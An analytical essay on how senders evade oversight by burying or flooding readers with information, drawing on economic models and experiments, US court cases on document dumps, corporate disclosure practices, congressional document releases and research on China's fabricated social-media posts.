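The problem resembles traffic congestion because each sender ignores the extra work that one more message makes for the reader. A single sender who owned all the proposals and wanted attention for them would send cues about only two good ones. Overload also discourages senders from improving their proposals, since the reader can no longer find the good ones. In Stohl and colleagues' terms, this is inadvertent opacity, except that it comes from many senders who each behave reasonably.

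### One sender under a disclosure rule

A single sender could easily avoid this congestion but may prefer to cause it. In the next part of Persson's model, one seller offers a product with many aspects, only one of which affects whether it is worth buying. The consumer doesn't know which aspect that is and is already inclined to buy.

Without a disclosure law, the seller sends no cues, because drawing attention to the relevant aspect could only lose the sale. If a law requires a cue about that aspect, the seller complies but adds cues about irrelevant aspects, so that the consumer is less likely to pick out the one that matters. In Persson's Proposition 3, as the cost of sending cues approaches zero, the seller sends more and more irrelevant ones and the consumer's expected payoff falls. In the end the consumer buys the product, as they would have without the law.

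The disclosure law leads the seller to add irrelevant material here, because a seller who was free to stay silent would have done so. Persson's examples are mostly from consumer finance, including a Pew Health Group analysis of current accounts at the ten largest American banks, where the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long.

The result that disclosure laws achieve nothing comes from an extreme case, with an unlimited supply of irrelevant topics and almost free cues, so it doesn't show that these laws usually fail. The model also has only one reader. In practice, a journalist or a consumer group can spend a week on the 111 pages and tell everyone else about the overdraft fee. The seller would then have to confuse the most determined reader instead of the average one.

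### Plain labels on a complicated product

One fix is to regulate the form of a disclosure as well as its content, for example by requiring a short, clear label. Persson argues that a seller may respond by complicating the product.

Suppose a landlord splits a monthly rent of $2,000 into forty charges of $50 for maintenance, parking, laundry and so on. A tenant who has time to study two charges learns about only $100 of the cost. The landlord can also add fees and discounts that partly cancel out, without changing the total. Every label is still accurate and easy to read. As splitting becomes easier, each charge becomes so small that nothing learned from two of them could change the tenant's decision, and the tenant is no better off than with no information.

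If parliament demanded a plain one-page report on every inspection, the ministry could similarly divide the tunnel inspection into 300 tests of separate components and publish 300 plain pages.

Persson concludes that regulators may have to control the design of products, which is much harder than controlling what sellers write about them. Requiring the landlord to state the total would seem to solve the rent example, but the safety of a tunnel can't be added up into a single figure.

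Some evidence suggests that rules about form can help. In an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, senders who could make vague statements profited by using them to fool unsophisticated receivers. When the experimenters required precision, fewer kinds of sender disclosed anything, but unsophisticated receivers still did better overall. This was an easier test than the case Persson considers, in which a seller can redesign a product and still comply fully with a precision rule.

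### Why padding should give the sender away

A reader who knows all this might simply treat an overlong report as bad news. If every reader did so, padding would stop working.

The argument comes from research on withholding information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman has withheld something, the buyer should assume that the missing facts are very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

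*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) applies the same reasoning to complexity. Suppose ten firms have products that deserve ratings from 1 to 10. Each firm must publish its rating, but may do so either plainly or in a form too complicated for readers to understand.

1. If all ten choose the complicated form, readers assume the average rating, 5.5.
2. The firms rated 6 to 10 would do better to publish plainly, so they do.
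3. Readers now assume that a complicated report comes from a firm rated 1 to 5, with an average of 3. The firms rated 4 and 5 therefore switch to plain reports too.
4. This continues until only the firm rated 1 still has a reason to be complicated, and readers know exactly what its complicated report means.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. If it worked perfectly, the transport ministry would gain nothing by putting the fan test in a 600-page review, because the committee would infer from the review's length that the ministry was trying to hide something.

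Unraveling requires the sender to know how bad the news is. In Persson's model, the seller knows that the relevant aspect might put the consumer off, but not what the consumer would conclude after studying it. Sellers of good and bad products therefore have the same reason to pad, and the consumer can't tell from the padding whether a product is good. The ministry does know that its fans are broken, so the unraveling argument should apply to it. Unraveling also requires readers to be suspicious enough, which researchers can test.

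### An experiment with complicated sums

Jin and colleagues recruited 294 people, mostly students, to play a game on computers at Harvard Business School. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the players at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, and the receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and all the players knew this.

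The sender couldn't lie but could choose how long the report would be, from 1 to 20 numbers. The computer filled the report with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could show the receiver a single 3 or a table of twenty positive and negative numbers whose sum was 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to respond. After each round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

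Senders chose more than five numbers in 57% of rounds and at least fifteen in 38%. If unraveling had worked, only senders with a 1 would have had any reason to use long reports. Senders used them mainly when they had something to hide. Those with a 1 or a 2 chose at least fifteen numbers at least 72% of the time, compared with 13% for those with a 9 and 9% for those with a 10.

Longer reports led to larger errors. Guesses were off by an average of 0.23 when the report had up to five numbers and by 1.13 when it had fifteen or more. The errors also tended to favour the sender. When the secret number was 1, the average guess was 1.18 too high, and when it was 10, the average guess was only 0.40 too low.

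Part of this came from the time limit, since receivers ran out of time on nearly 10% of the longest reports and the computer then entered a random guess. Excluding those rounds, the average error on long reports was 0.91, still about four times the error on short ones. But the median guess was correct for every secret number, including the low ones that senders usually tried to hide. Most receivers did the sum correctly, and the senders profited from a minority of guesses that were badly wrong.

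Practice helped only modestly. The average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten, while senders with a 1 increased their average from about 14 numbers to 16. By contrast, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, but only without repeated feedback. People seem to learn what a missing number means faster than they learn what a complicated one means.

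### Naivety or overconfidence

One explanation is that receivers didn't realise why senders chose long reports. Another is that they understood why but were too confident in their own arithmetic.

Overconfidence could cause the errors. A receiver who quickly adds up twenty numbers and gets 10 should suspect a mistake and guess lower, because a long report was nearly eight times as likely to come from a sender with a 1 as from a sender with a 10. A receiver who is sure of the sum will guess 10.

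After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what the average secret number had been for reports of different lengths. Only 12.6% overestimated it for the longest reports, and the players as a group were too suspicious, putting the average at 2.5 when it was 3.6. Yet their average guess for these reports during the game was 4.2. They knew that long reports tended to mean low numbers but mostly failed to use that knowledge.

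In some sessions the players also took a paid test with four sums of twenty numbers. About a third of the 160 who took it thought they had got more sums right than they had. Jin and colleagues then modelled the receivers' decisions and checked which assumptions best reproduced their guesses. Adding overconfidence improved the fit far more than adding the measured level of naivety, which helped slightly on its own and not at all once overconfidence was included.

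This evidence favours overconfidence but isn't conclusive. The players had no financial reason to report their beliefs carefully, and they may have held different beliefs during the game. The model also describes an average receiver because there was too little data to study each person separately.

The two explanations have different remedies. Naive readers need to be warned about why companies write long reports, while overconfident readers already know why but need help reading them. Jin and colleagues suggest offering to sell players a calculator, and expect overconfident players to undervalue it. A committee that trusts its researchers to get through 40,000 files might likewise see no reason to pay for an index.

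The game is closer to Persson's landlord than to a document dump. Receivers could see every number, and each one counted towards the answer, so there was no single damaging item to miss. The experiment is good evidence that unnecessary complexity misleads people even when they know the sender's motives, but only indirect evidence about irrelevant documents.

### Letting the sender choose what to show

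Readers who can't handle long reports could ask for short ones, but someone then has to decide what to include. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the sender decides.

The participants were 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability, and each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, while in the yellow urn 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The sender saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to the receiver. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

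Some groups of senders could show one ball and others three. They chose from that same number of balls, from 10, or from 50, and the receivers knew how many. Farina and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between the true colour and the receiver's answer, where 0 means the receiver learned nothing and 1 means the receiver was always right.

| Balls the sender could show | No extra balls to choose from | 10 to choose from | 50 to choose from |
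|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

When senders could show three balls, having 50 to choose from removed most of the information from what they showed. Ten balls from the yellow urn have about a 7% chance of including at least three As, compared with 90% for the red urn, so showing three As is strong evidence for red. With 50 balls, the chance for the yellow urn rises to 89%, so almost every sender can show three As, and doing so is very weak evidence for either urn.

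In the table, the fall from 0.59 to 0.15 is statistically significant, but the small rise from 0.59 to 0.62 and the decline across the top row are not. Being allowed to show three balls instead of one greatly improved accuracy when there were ten to choose from, but made no significant difference when there were 50.

Receivers understood that senders were selecting which ball to show. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average if the sender had only that ball, and at 64% if the sender had 50. But they didn't adjust enough, and in the groups where senders chose one ball from 50, their estimates were about 10 percentage points too high given how senders actually chose.

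Requiring senders to show the full number of balls allowed would have changed little, because senders who had more than that already showed between 95% and 100% of the limit. Farina and colleagues point out that allowing or requiring senders to show more should help, unless the limit exists because the receiver can't take in any more, as is the case for most of the overseers in this account.

The difference between 0.59 and 0.15 is a reason for an overseer to select the evidence rather than let the sender select it. A receiver who could pick three of the 50 balls at random would be in roughly the same position as one whose sender had only three balls, because every ball is evidence about the urn. Similarly, an overseer can learn a lot from a few random files about whether a ministry's inspections are generally sound, but the odds of finding one particular fan test are still those given at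 the start of this section.

Some senders also declined to mislead. Among those who could show three balls out of 50, 17% showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. Without these senders, receivers would have learned even less.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In both experiments the players met at random and anonymously, so no sender could acquire a reputation. A parliamentary committee, by contrast, deals with the same ministry every year. If it found that last year's 600-page review hid a failed inspection, it can read this year's more carefully or cut the ministry's budget. A ministry that expects this has a reason to be brief. But it could also publish 600 pages every year, even when nothing has gone wrong, so that the committee could not tell from a review's length whether it hid something.

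Senders may respond to suspicion that receivers don't feel. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, compared senders who had one number to disclose or withhold with senders who had two. Disclosure of the worst numbers rose from 16.5% with one number to 33.4% with two, because senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of anything missing, but receivers did not. An overseer with a reputation for being tough might therefore get franker reports without reading them any more closely.

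The players also had unusually good information about each other. In the game with sums, every report could have been a single number, so any extra length was the sender's choice. In the game with urns, the receiver knew how many balls the sender had. A committee usually doesn't know how short a tunnel report could reasonably be or how many inspections the ministry carried out, so it is harder for it to judge when to be suspicious. But it has more than 60 seconds and can ask questions.

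Expert readers complicate the argument further, because they may want the detail that confuses other readers. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith (2022) compared the complexity of American companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 with how their share prices moved around the earnings announcement. Companies with very good or very bad news wrote more complex reports than those in between, although the differences were only a fraction of a point on a standard readability index.

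In one model of why managers add irrelevant detail, only some investors can follow a technical report. A manager with excellent news includes technical detail because experts will appreciate it, and a manager with terrible news adds irrelevant detail that looks similar to non-experts. A manager with moderately bad news may prefer to write simply, since experts would recognise padding and assume the news was worse. In one version of the model, investors on average react better to complex reports than to simple ones. A committee without expert help that took every long report as a sign of bad news would sometimes punish the ministry with the most thorough inspections.

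## Document dumps in courts, companies and governments

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A party with something to hide has to hand the documents over, so it has the same reason as Persson's seller to add irrelevant ones. Its opponent usually has a deadline and pays lawyers by the hour to read what it receives.

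A delivery of documents is a dump if it is unsorted, padded with duplicates and irrelevant material, or too late for anyone to read before the hearing. A large delivery isn't necessarily a dump, because a bank sued over 10,000 mortgages has to hand over many documents.

### An unread hard drive

A dispute between the owners of Drymax, a North Carolina company that sells athletic socks, produced an extreme example. In March 2011 Drymax's president, William Blythe, requested documents from his opponents, including another company, Hickory Brands. They had not responded by November, when Blythe went to court. They then agreed to deliver the relevant emails by 3 January 2012.

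According to Judge Gale (2012) in *Blythe v. Bell*, Hickory Brands then hired a local contractor, Computer Ants, whose owner had never done forensic computer work for a lawsuit. The contractor copied emails from 35 computers, six servers and three hard drives, and searched them for terms that Blythe's lawyers had suggested. Hickory Brands sent the results on a hard drive without checking them. Its president later testified that this was a decision "not to review it period".

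The drive had no index. Blythe's lawyers said that it separated attachments from their emails, that they couldn't see who had sent an email without opening it, and that they could search only file names. A second drive, in March, contained the same material with some additions. The lawyers had to split it into 19 parts and run them on five computers for four days before they could start reading.

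The two drives held about 3.5 million documents. After Blythe's lawyers complained, the other side took several weeks to prepare a proper delivery, removing nearly 2.3 million duplicates and a great deal of irrelevant material. About 300,000 documents remained, less than a tenth of the original number.

The drives also contained Hickory Brands' correspondence with its own lawyers, which the law normally protects as privileged. The company's list of privileged documents had 511 entries. It asked for the drives back, but Gale refused and held that the company had lost the privilege. Hickory Brands had argued that its limited precautions were reasonable for such a large delivery. Gale thought a larger delivery called for more care, and noted that nobody had checked even a sample.

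Blythe's lawyers had urged the court not to condone a "document dump", but Gale based the loss of privilege on the company's lack of precautions and didn't decide whether it had dumped the documents deliberately. Gale also didn't identify a damaging document that the company was trying to hide. A company trying to hide one would probably have looked at the drive first. The president explained that reading the emails would not have been a sensible use of the company's time. That is believable, but it meant that Blythe's lawyers had to read them instead.

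### What Rule 34 requires

Federal courts deal with unsorted deliveries mainly through Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34* reproduces. The sender must either hand over documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. If the request doesn't specify a format for electronic files, the sender must provide them in the format it ordinarily uses or another reasonably usable one.

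In *Money Mailer, LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington read this rule as a ban on dumping large, poorly organised sets of documents on an opponent. In another case, described by JD Supra, Magistrate Judge Grewal accepted the format of some files but found that a "grab-bag" of them still broke the rule, because the sender hadn't organised them in either of the permitted ways.

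The option to hand over documents as the sender keeps them limits what a recipient can demand. eDiscovery Today's *No Further Organizing Needed for Production, Court Rules* (2024) describes a case in which the plaintiffs complained that the defendants hadn't said which request each email answered. Judge Dudek ruled that the defendants didn't have to. That is reasonable for emails that come with metadata, such as sender and date, because the recipient can sort them. The arrangement is less helpful when the sender's files are badly organized. If the transport ministry always kept its fan tests in a folder called "airflow variances", it could hand over the folder unchanged.

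Rule 34 also does little about padding or lateness. Even if Hickory Brands had sent all 3.5 million documents in perfect order, Blythe's lawyers would still have had 2.3 million duplicates to get through. To deal with padding or lateness, a recipient usually has to ask the judge to set limits or enforce a deadline.

### Prosecutors and the open file

Prosecutors have a stricter duty to disclose evidence than parties to a civil lawsuit. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Constitution has required them to give defendants any favourable evidence that is important enough to affect guilt or punishment. *Big Data and Brady Disclosures* (Chen, 2024) explains that good faith is no excuse for withholding it. But the police now pass on so much data that prosecutors often can't read it all, and many respond by giving the defence everything they have, which is called an "open file". Courts disagree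 about whether that is enough to meet their duty.

The leading case involved Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron. Before the trial, Skilling and other defendants complained in *United States v. Causey* that prosecutors were burying them in more than 80 million pages. Reading that many at a page a minute would take one person about 670 years of full-time work. By the appeal, the file had grown to several hundred million pages, and Skilling argued that prosecutors had not pointed to a single favourable document in it.

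The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Skilling* (2009). It held that prosecutors generally don't have to point a defendant to favourable evidence in a larger set of documents. It also gave the prosecutors credit for making the file searchable, indexing parts of it, and picking out "hot documents" that they thought were important to their case or possibly useful to Skilling's defence. The judges saw no sign that prosecutors had hidden anything, and thought the prosecutors were no better placed than Skilling to find favourable evidence.

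The court left room for exceptions. Prosecutors might violate *Brady* if they padded the file with pointless material or made it unduly hard to use, and they may not hide a document that they know to be favourable. The hot documents were a better starting point than the whole file, but according to Chen there were 300,000 pages of them, which would take 5,000 hours to read at a page a minute.

In *United States v. Hsia* (1998), a federal trial judge in Washington had taken a stricter view. Prosecutors had given the defendant, Maria Hsia, 600,000 documents. The judge held that they couldn't leave her to search for the favourable ones and had to identify any they knew about.

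In 2020, a judge of the same court followed *Hsia* in *United States v. Saffarinia*, which Federal Tax Crimes' *Excellent Decision for D.C. District Court on Brady Disclosures* (2020) quotes at length. Prosecutors had delivered about 3.5 million pages, with a searchable database and a binder of key documents. They told the judge they were hesitant to promise that they would find all the evidence favourable to the defence in 1.2 million documents. The judge ordered them to identify only the favourable evidence they already knew about.

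Under both *Skilling* and *Hsia*, prosecutors can't deliberately hide a favourable document in a huge file. If they know about such a document and simply leave it there, *Hsia* requires them to point it out, but under *Skilling* the defendant would probably have to show bad faith. Chen notes that direct evidence of bad faith is rare.

One argument for the *Skilling* approach is that each side should prepare its own case. In *United States v. Parks*, another appeals court refused to make prosecutors transcribe 65 hours of recordings that the defence had been able to listen to for 13 months. Prosecutors may also fail to recognise a document that helps the defence, because its value can depend on an argument the defence hasn't made yet.

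The judge in *United States v. Blankenship* thought prosecutors were far better placed than the defendant to find evidence favourable to the defence, because they know which witnesses and evidence they will use. Which side is better placed probably depends on the document. A prosecutor can easily see that a witness used to tell a different story, but may not realise that a hotel receipt supports an alibi.

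*Hsia* seems the better rule, because prosecutors can easily point out a document they have already recognised. But it has a serious weakness, which Kim describes in *Buried in Plain Sight*. The duty covers only what prosecutors know, so those who haven't read a file may have nothing to point out. Hickory Brands, by contrast, lost its privilege because it didn't read its files. To address the weakness, Chen proposes that trial judges order prosecutors to take reasonable steps to look for favourable evidence.

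Even under such an order, someone would have to read the material in time. Kim estimates that a terabyte can hold about 10 million pages, which would take 19 years to read at a page a minute without stopping. Most convictions come from guilty pleas, so a case can end before either side has read the file.

The two sides may disagree about whether a file is searchable. In a 2025 case that Kim describes, defence lawyers said they had received more than 60 million pages with no index and no way to search them. The government said the files were searchable, and a magistrate judge accepted this. Presidential pardons ended the case in January 2026.

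### A plan to bury one letter

There was no evidence in *Skilling* that prosecutors meant to hide anything, but in another case a prosecutor suggested it in writing. In March 2020 a team in Manhattan was prosecuting Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad, an Iranian businessman accused of moving more than $115 million through American banks in breach of sanctions. The team realised that it had never given the defence a letter that the German bank Commerzbank had sent to the US Treasury.

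One prosecutor suggested handing the letter over immediately. A colleague recommended waiting until the next day to "bury it in some other documents" (Associated Press, 2021). ABA Journal's *Incensed judge orders every federal prosecutor in Manhattan to read her decision* reports that the prosecutors spent nearly 20 hours discussing how to deliver it.

The defence lawyers noticed the new letter within an hour and complained that it would have helped them. The jury convicted Sadr, but prosecutors later dropped the case, and Judge Alison Nathan threw out the verdict.

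WGBH's *Federal Prosecutors Discussed Burying Evidence in Troubled New York Case* (2020) reported that the prosecutors denied acting in bad faith. Nathan called for a full investigation by the Justice Department but found no evidence that they had intentionally withheld key evidence or misled the court, according to Associated Press' *Judge urges probe of possible misconduct by NY prosecutors* (2021), even though an email had proposed burying a document.

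The plan probably failed because the defence lawyers knew the existing evidence well enough to recognise a new document. It might have worked in a file the size of Skilling's, where they couldn't have read everything already in it.

### Bad news and unrelated press releases

American companies must file a Form 8-K with the SEC to report major events that happen between their quarterly reports. Accounting researchers Jessica Watkins, Caleb Rawson and Brady Twedt examined nearly 50,000 of these filings from 2005 to 2018. They left out earnings news and included only filings made on a day when the company also issued a press release.

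*Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings* (Roddel, 2023), written for the University of Notre Dame, reports that about 40% of the SEC filings studied contained bad news. In 33% of cases, the accompanying press release was about something else. Companies with bad news were more likely to issue an unrelated release than companies with good or neutral news, and the releases tended to be simpler than the filings.

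The technology company Nuance Communications disclosed in a 2017 filing that it had dismissed an executive vice president. Its press release that day was about an award from a trade magazine. By contrast, when the network equipment maker Netgear reported a new board member in 2011, its press release described the person's qualifications.

This tactic doesn't require a long document, since an 8-K about a dismissal can be short and clear. The company creates competing news by giving investors and reporters something easier to read on the same day. Managers also tended to file bad news on Fridays or after the market closed, as they did in the research on earnings.

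The tactic seems to work, at least for a while. Fewer people read the filings that came with unrelated releases, and share prices took longer to reflect the news. The delay can benefit someone who is about to sell shares, and managers with bad news were more likely to issue an unrelated release when they had a stock sale coming up.

That link to stock sales is the best evidence that some of this is deliberate, but anyone preparing to sell shares has a reason to publicise good news, even with no bad news to hide. The study also can't show what happened at a particular company. Nuance, for example, may simply have announced its award on the day the magazine published it.

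### Trivial information and buried facts

The Supreme Court's warning in *TSC Industries v. Northway* about an avalanche of trivial information came from a takeover dispute. TSC's shareholders were voting on whether to sell the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned about a third of its voting shares. Northway, a shareholder, complained that TSC's proxy statement, the document it sent shareholders before the vote, had left out facts about how much control National already had.

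Lexplug's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc* summarises the stricter test that the Court adopted, under which the missing fact had to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Companies can therefore leave out trivia without much risk, which weakens the excuse that they padded a document for fear of lawsuits.

But the test doesn't penalise a company for including trivia. The phrase "total mix" also lets companies argue that shareholders already had access to a fact the company published elsewhere. The "buried facts" doctrine, which the court explained in *Werner*, partly fills this gap because it requires more than publishing a fact somewhere.

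Because the doctrine doesn't depend on motive, it protects shareholders against burying better than *Skilling* protects criminal defendants, who would probably need evidence of bad faith. It is odd for the law to protect investments better than liberty, but a company writes its own proxy statement, while prosecutors mostly pass on documents that other people wrote.

Neither *TSC* nor the buried facts doctrine is likely to stop companies from issuing unrelated press releases. A short 8-K that plainly reports a dismissal leaves nothing out and buries nothing, and a company is free to announce an award on the same day.

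### The Kavanaugh documents

Legislators can't usually ask a judge for more time, so a late delivery can be harder for them to handle. On the evening of 3 September 2018, the Labor Day public holiday, the Senate Judiciary Committee received about 42,000 pages from Brett Kavanaugh's years as a lawyer in George W. Bush's White House. Its hearing on his nomination to the Supreme Court opened the next day. The pages came from a lawyer for Bush, whose team had been sending documents in batches since August.

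Democrats asked for a delay because no senator could read the 42,000 pages before the hearing. Republicans replied that their staff had finished reviewing every page that night. At a page a minute, that would take 700 hours, or ten hours for each of 70 people. A review that quick must have relied on a large team, software or skimming.

Nobody has shown that the Bush lawyer timed the delivery to hide something. The delivery was late partly because of the hearing date, which the committee's Republican majority had set. The National Archives, which was doing its own review of the records, had said it couldn't finish until the end of October, so the majority knew that an early hearing would leave less time to read them.

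The Democrats complained about the whole batch of documents, not one damaging page, so they had no particular fact to find. They still had about a month before the Senate confirmed Kavanaugh on 6 October. The late delivery mainly stopped them from using the documents to prepare for the first days of questioning.

### A moratorium in a budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages by 215 votes to 214. Two of those pages barred states from enforcing most of their own laws on AI for ten years. In early June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known about this moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had, which could have defeated it.

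A House committee had published and debated the provision more than a week before the vote, newspapers had reported on it, and 40 state attorneys general had signed a letter against it. There is little sign that its supporters meant to hide it from their colleagues. It reached Greene as part of a very long bill on taxes and spending, which members had many other reasons to support or oppose.

House rules normally give members 72 hours to read a bill before a vote, but the majority can waive this. In this case, party leaders published their last changes in the evening, and the House voted shortly before seven the next morning. More time might not have helped Greene, since the moratorium had been public for much longer than 72 hours.

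Senate rules bar provisions unrelated to the budget from this kind of bill. Supporters of the moratorium got round this by making the ban a condition for receiving federal money. But by then the ban was widely known, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Greene's late discovery did no lasting harm because the Senate still had to vote on the bill.

### The Epstein files

In November 2025 Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The law gave the department 30 days and required a searchable format. The largest release came on 30 January 2026, about six weeks late, and the department said it had published nearly 3.5 million pages in total. At a page a minute, one person would need about 29 years of full-time work to read them all.

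In mid-February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told Congress in a letter that the department had released all the records the law required. Mediaite reported that some members of Congress, including Republicans such as Nancy Mace, didn't accept this. The letter also listed more than 300 prominent people, among them Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg. The law required a list of officials and other politically important people mentioned in the files for any reason. Such a list is a poor guide to the files because it doesn't distinguish people who dealt with Epstein from people whose names merely came up.

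A writer for the *Columbia Journalism Review* called the volume indigestible, but readers had already built tools to make the material easier to use. One was Jmail, which uses AI and presents Epstein's emails as if in an ordinary inbox. Reporters soon found emails in which the founder of a science magazine had sought money from Epstein. Others found old emails between a Hollywood agent and Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, and several of the agent's music clients left.

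Many more people wanted to read these files than would look at a tunnel inspection, so an embarrassing email was much less likely to go unnoticed. But some readers were conspiracy theorists who mistook a professor's emails about research on newborn babies for a code, and people protested at the professor's office.

No evidence has emerged that the department released so many pages to hide particular ones. The law required it to publish nearly everything, so a huge release was to be expected. Mediaite columnist Colby Hall called the affair a cover-up, but mainly because nobody outside the department could check whether the release was complete. Jmail can search only what the department published, so it can't help with that check.

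## Flooding overseers with more than they can read

Flooding an overseer with material can succeed even when the material hides nothing, because it uses up time the overseer would have spent on other things. Burying a fact, by contrast, fails if somebody finds it. How well flooding works depends on who receives the material.

Official bodies often have to process whatever they receive. A legislature has to deal with amendments and an agency has to consider public comments, so a flood of either can delay or stop their work. But official bodies also have rules of procedure, and usually a chair who can enforce them against the sender.

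The public has no duty to read anything, so a voter who hears forty government announcements in a week can ignore them all. This saves the voter time, but it also suits a sender who wants to avoid scrutiny, and voters have no chair who can reject the announcements on their behalf.

### Citizens who see the same facts and disagree

In Persson's model, the reader runs out of time, but *Controlling Collective Attention*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2025), describes a different mechanism. In his model, a politician can disclose only a limited amount of information and chooses how many policy issues to spread it over. Citizens can hold the politician to account only if enough of them act together. Gans argues that spreading the information thinly over many issues, which he calls flooding, maximizes disagreement among citizens and so prevents them from coordinating.

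The idea that people can disagree about the same facts comes from *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2019). In one example, a buyer and a seller judge whether an object is valuable by studying past objects. An object is valuable if all its attributes, such as size and weight, fall within certain ranges, but neither person knows the ranges. They will largely agree if there are few attributes and many past objects, but with ten attributes and only 20 past objects, many different ranges fit the evidence. In the case Liang calculated, there is a 99% chance that the evidence allows them to disagree enough to trade.

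Suppose the transport ministry publishes 60 inspection results a year. If all 60 are about tunnels and 20 are failures, few people will deny that the tunnels have a problem. If the 60 results instead cover 30 subjects, with two results each, the public might learn that one tunnel test failed and one passed. One voter concludes that the ministry neglects tunnels, another blames the failure on bad luck, and a third is more worried about buses. All three may be unhappy with the ministry, but no single complaint has enough support to force an inquiry.

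People may also hold back because they expect others to disagree. Liang describes two state governors deciding whether to impose a strict lockdown during an epidemic, when the lockdown works only if both impose it. A governor who thinks the disease is dangerous may still choose the weaker policy for fear that the other has read the same figures differently. Likewise, a legislator alarmed by the tunnel results might not want to be the only one calling for an inquiry.

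In Gans's model, politicians with unfavourable private information flood citizens with information to prevent an investigation. Those with favourable information choose an intermediate level of disclosure, which helps their reputation but still lets citizens examine them. In some equilibria the two groups behave differently, so citizens can tell them apart. In others, all politicians release vast but shallow information, which Gans calls "transparency theater". Citizens then learn nothing from a politician's flooding, just as the committee learns nothing from the length of a review that runs to 600 pages every year.

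Flooding is the better strategy only when the stakes of an investigation are asymmetric, communication technology makes it possible to cover many issues, and citizens differ in how they process information. Asymmetric stakes presumably mean that a politician with something to hide would lose much more from an investigation than an honest politician would gain. Social media has probably made the second condition more common.

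This is a theory, so it shows how flooding could work but not how often it does. Gans's flooding also differs from sending a committee 40,000 files, because the politician has a limited amount to disclose and citizens struggle to interpret it, so a search tool wouldn't help them much. It would help more if the committee demanded every result on one subject, since Liang found that disagreement disappears as people see more data on a fixed number of attributes.

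### Fabricated posts in China

The best evidence about flooding the public comes from China. Many people believed that the Chinese government paid a large number of commentators, known as the "50c party", 50 cents a post to argue with its critics online. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this belief using emails that an anonymous blogger had leaked from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people.

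The emails contained 43,757 posts that commentators had sent in to show they had done their assignments. More than 200 government agencies, including the district's tax bureau and its court, had written 99.3% of them. King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any other payment per post.

They also found that no post in a random sample of 200 debated with critics or taunted foreign countries. About 80% of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

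To find out whether Zhanggong was typical, King and colleagues randomly sampled 100 counties with a similar propaganda office. They looked for accounts that had interacted with the county government's page and had ten followers or fewer, reasoning that such accounts exist mainly to post for the government. Cheerleading made up 64% of those accounts' posts, and arguments about controversial issues only 4%.

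They then wrote to a sample of the account holders, posing as ordinary users who admired their comments, and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes. Among people the leak had already identified as commentators, 57% said yes, as did 19% of other users. Only 6.5% replied, but the close match between 59% and 57% is good evidence that the method found the right accounts.

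King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. They worked out how many posts Zhanggong district produced per internet user and scaled this up, first to its province and then to the whole country. The first step uses about 20 million internet users for the province, but the second uses 14.7 million. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million internet users gives about 330 million posts. Either estimate holds only if the rest of the country produced posts at roughly the same rate as this one district.

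Even 448 million posts is a small number for the Chinese internet. King and colleagues estimated that 212 million of them went on commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts a year, so roughly one post in 380 there was fabricated. The fabricated posts would hardly have distracted anyone if they had been spread evenly over the year.

But the posts came in bursts. On the day of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5.30pm about the violence. By 8pm it had reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came around the Qingming festival, when families honour their dead and protests have often taken place.

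King and colleagues concluded that the government was trying to distract people from events that could bring crowds onto the streets. It mostly left complaints about officials alone, perhaps because complaints help the central government judge local leaders. Like Gans's politicians, it seems to have worried more about citizens acting together than about what they knew.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the posts avoided arguments. King and colleagues acknowledge that the commentators may have been unmotivated officials doing routine propaganda, but they think the timing of the bursts suggests a purpose. Some of the bursts are weak evidence of a purpose, because any propaganda office would probably praise martyrs on a day for remembering the dead. The burst after the Shanshan riots is harder to explain as routine. King and colleagues also could not measure whether the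 posts distracted anyone.

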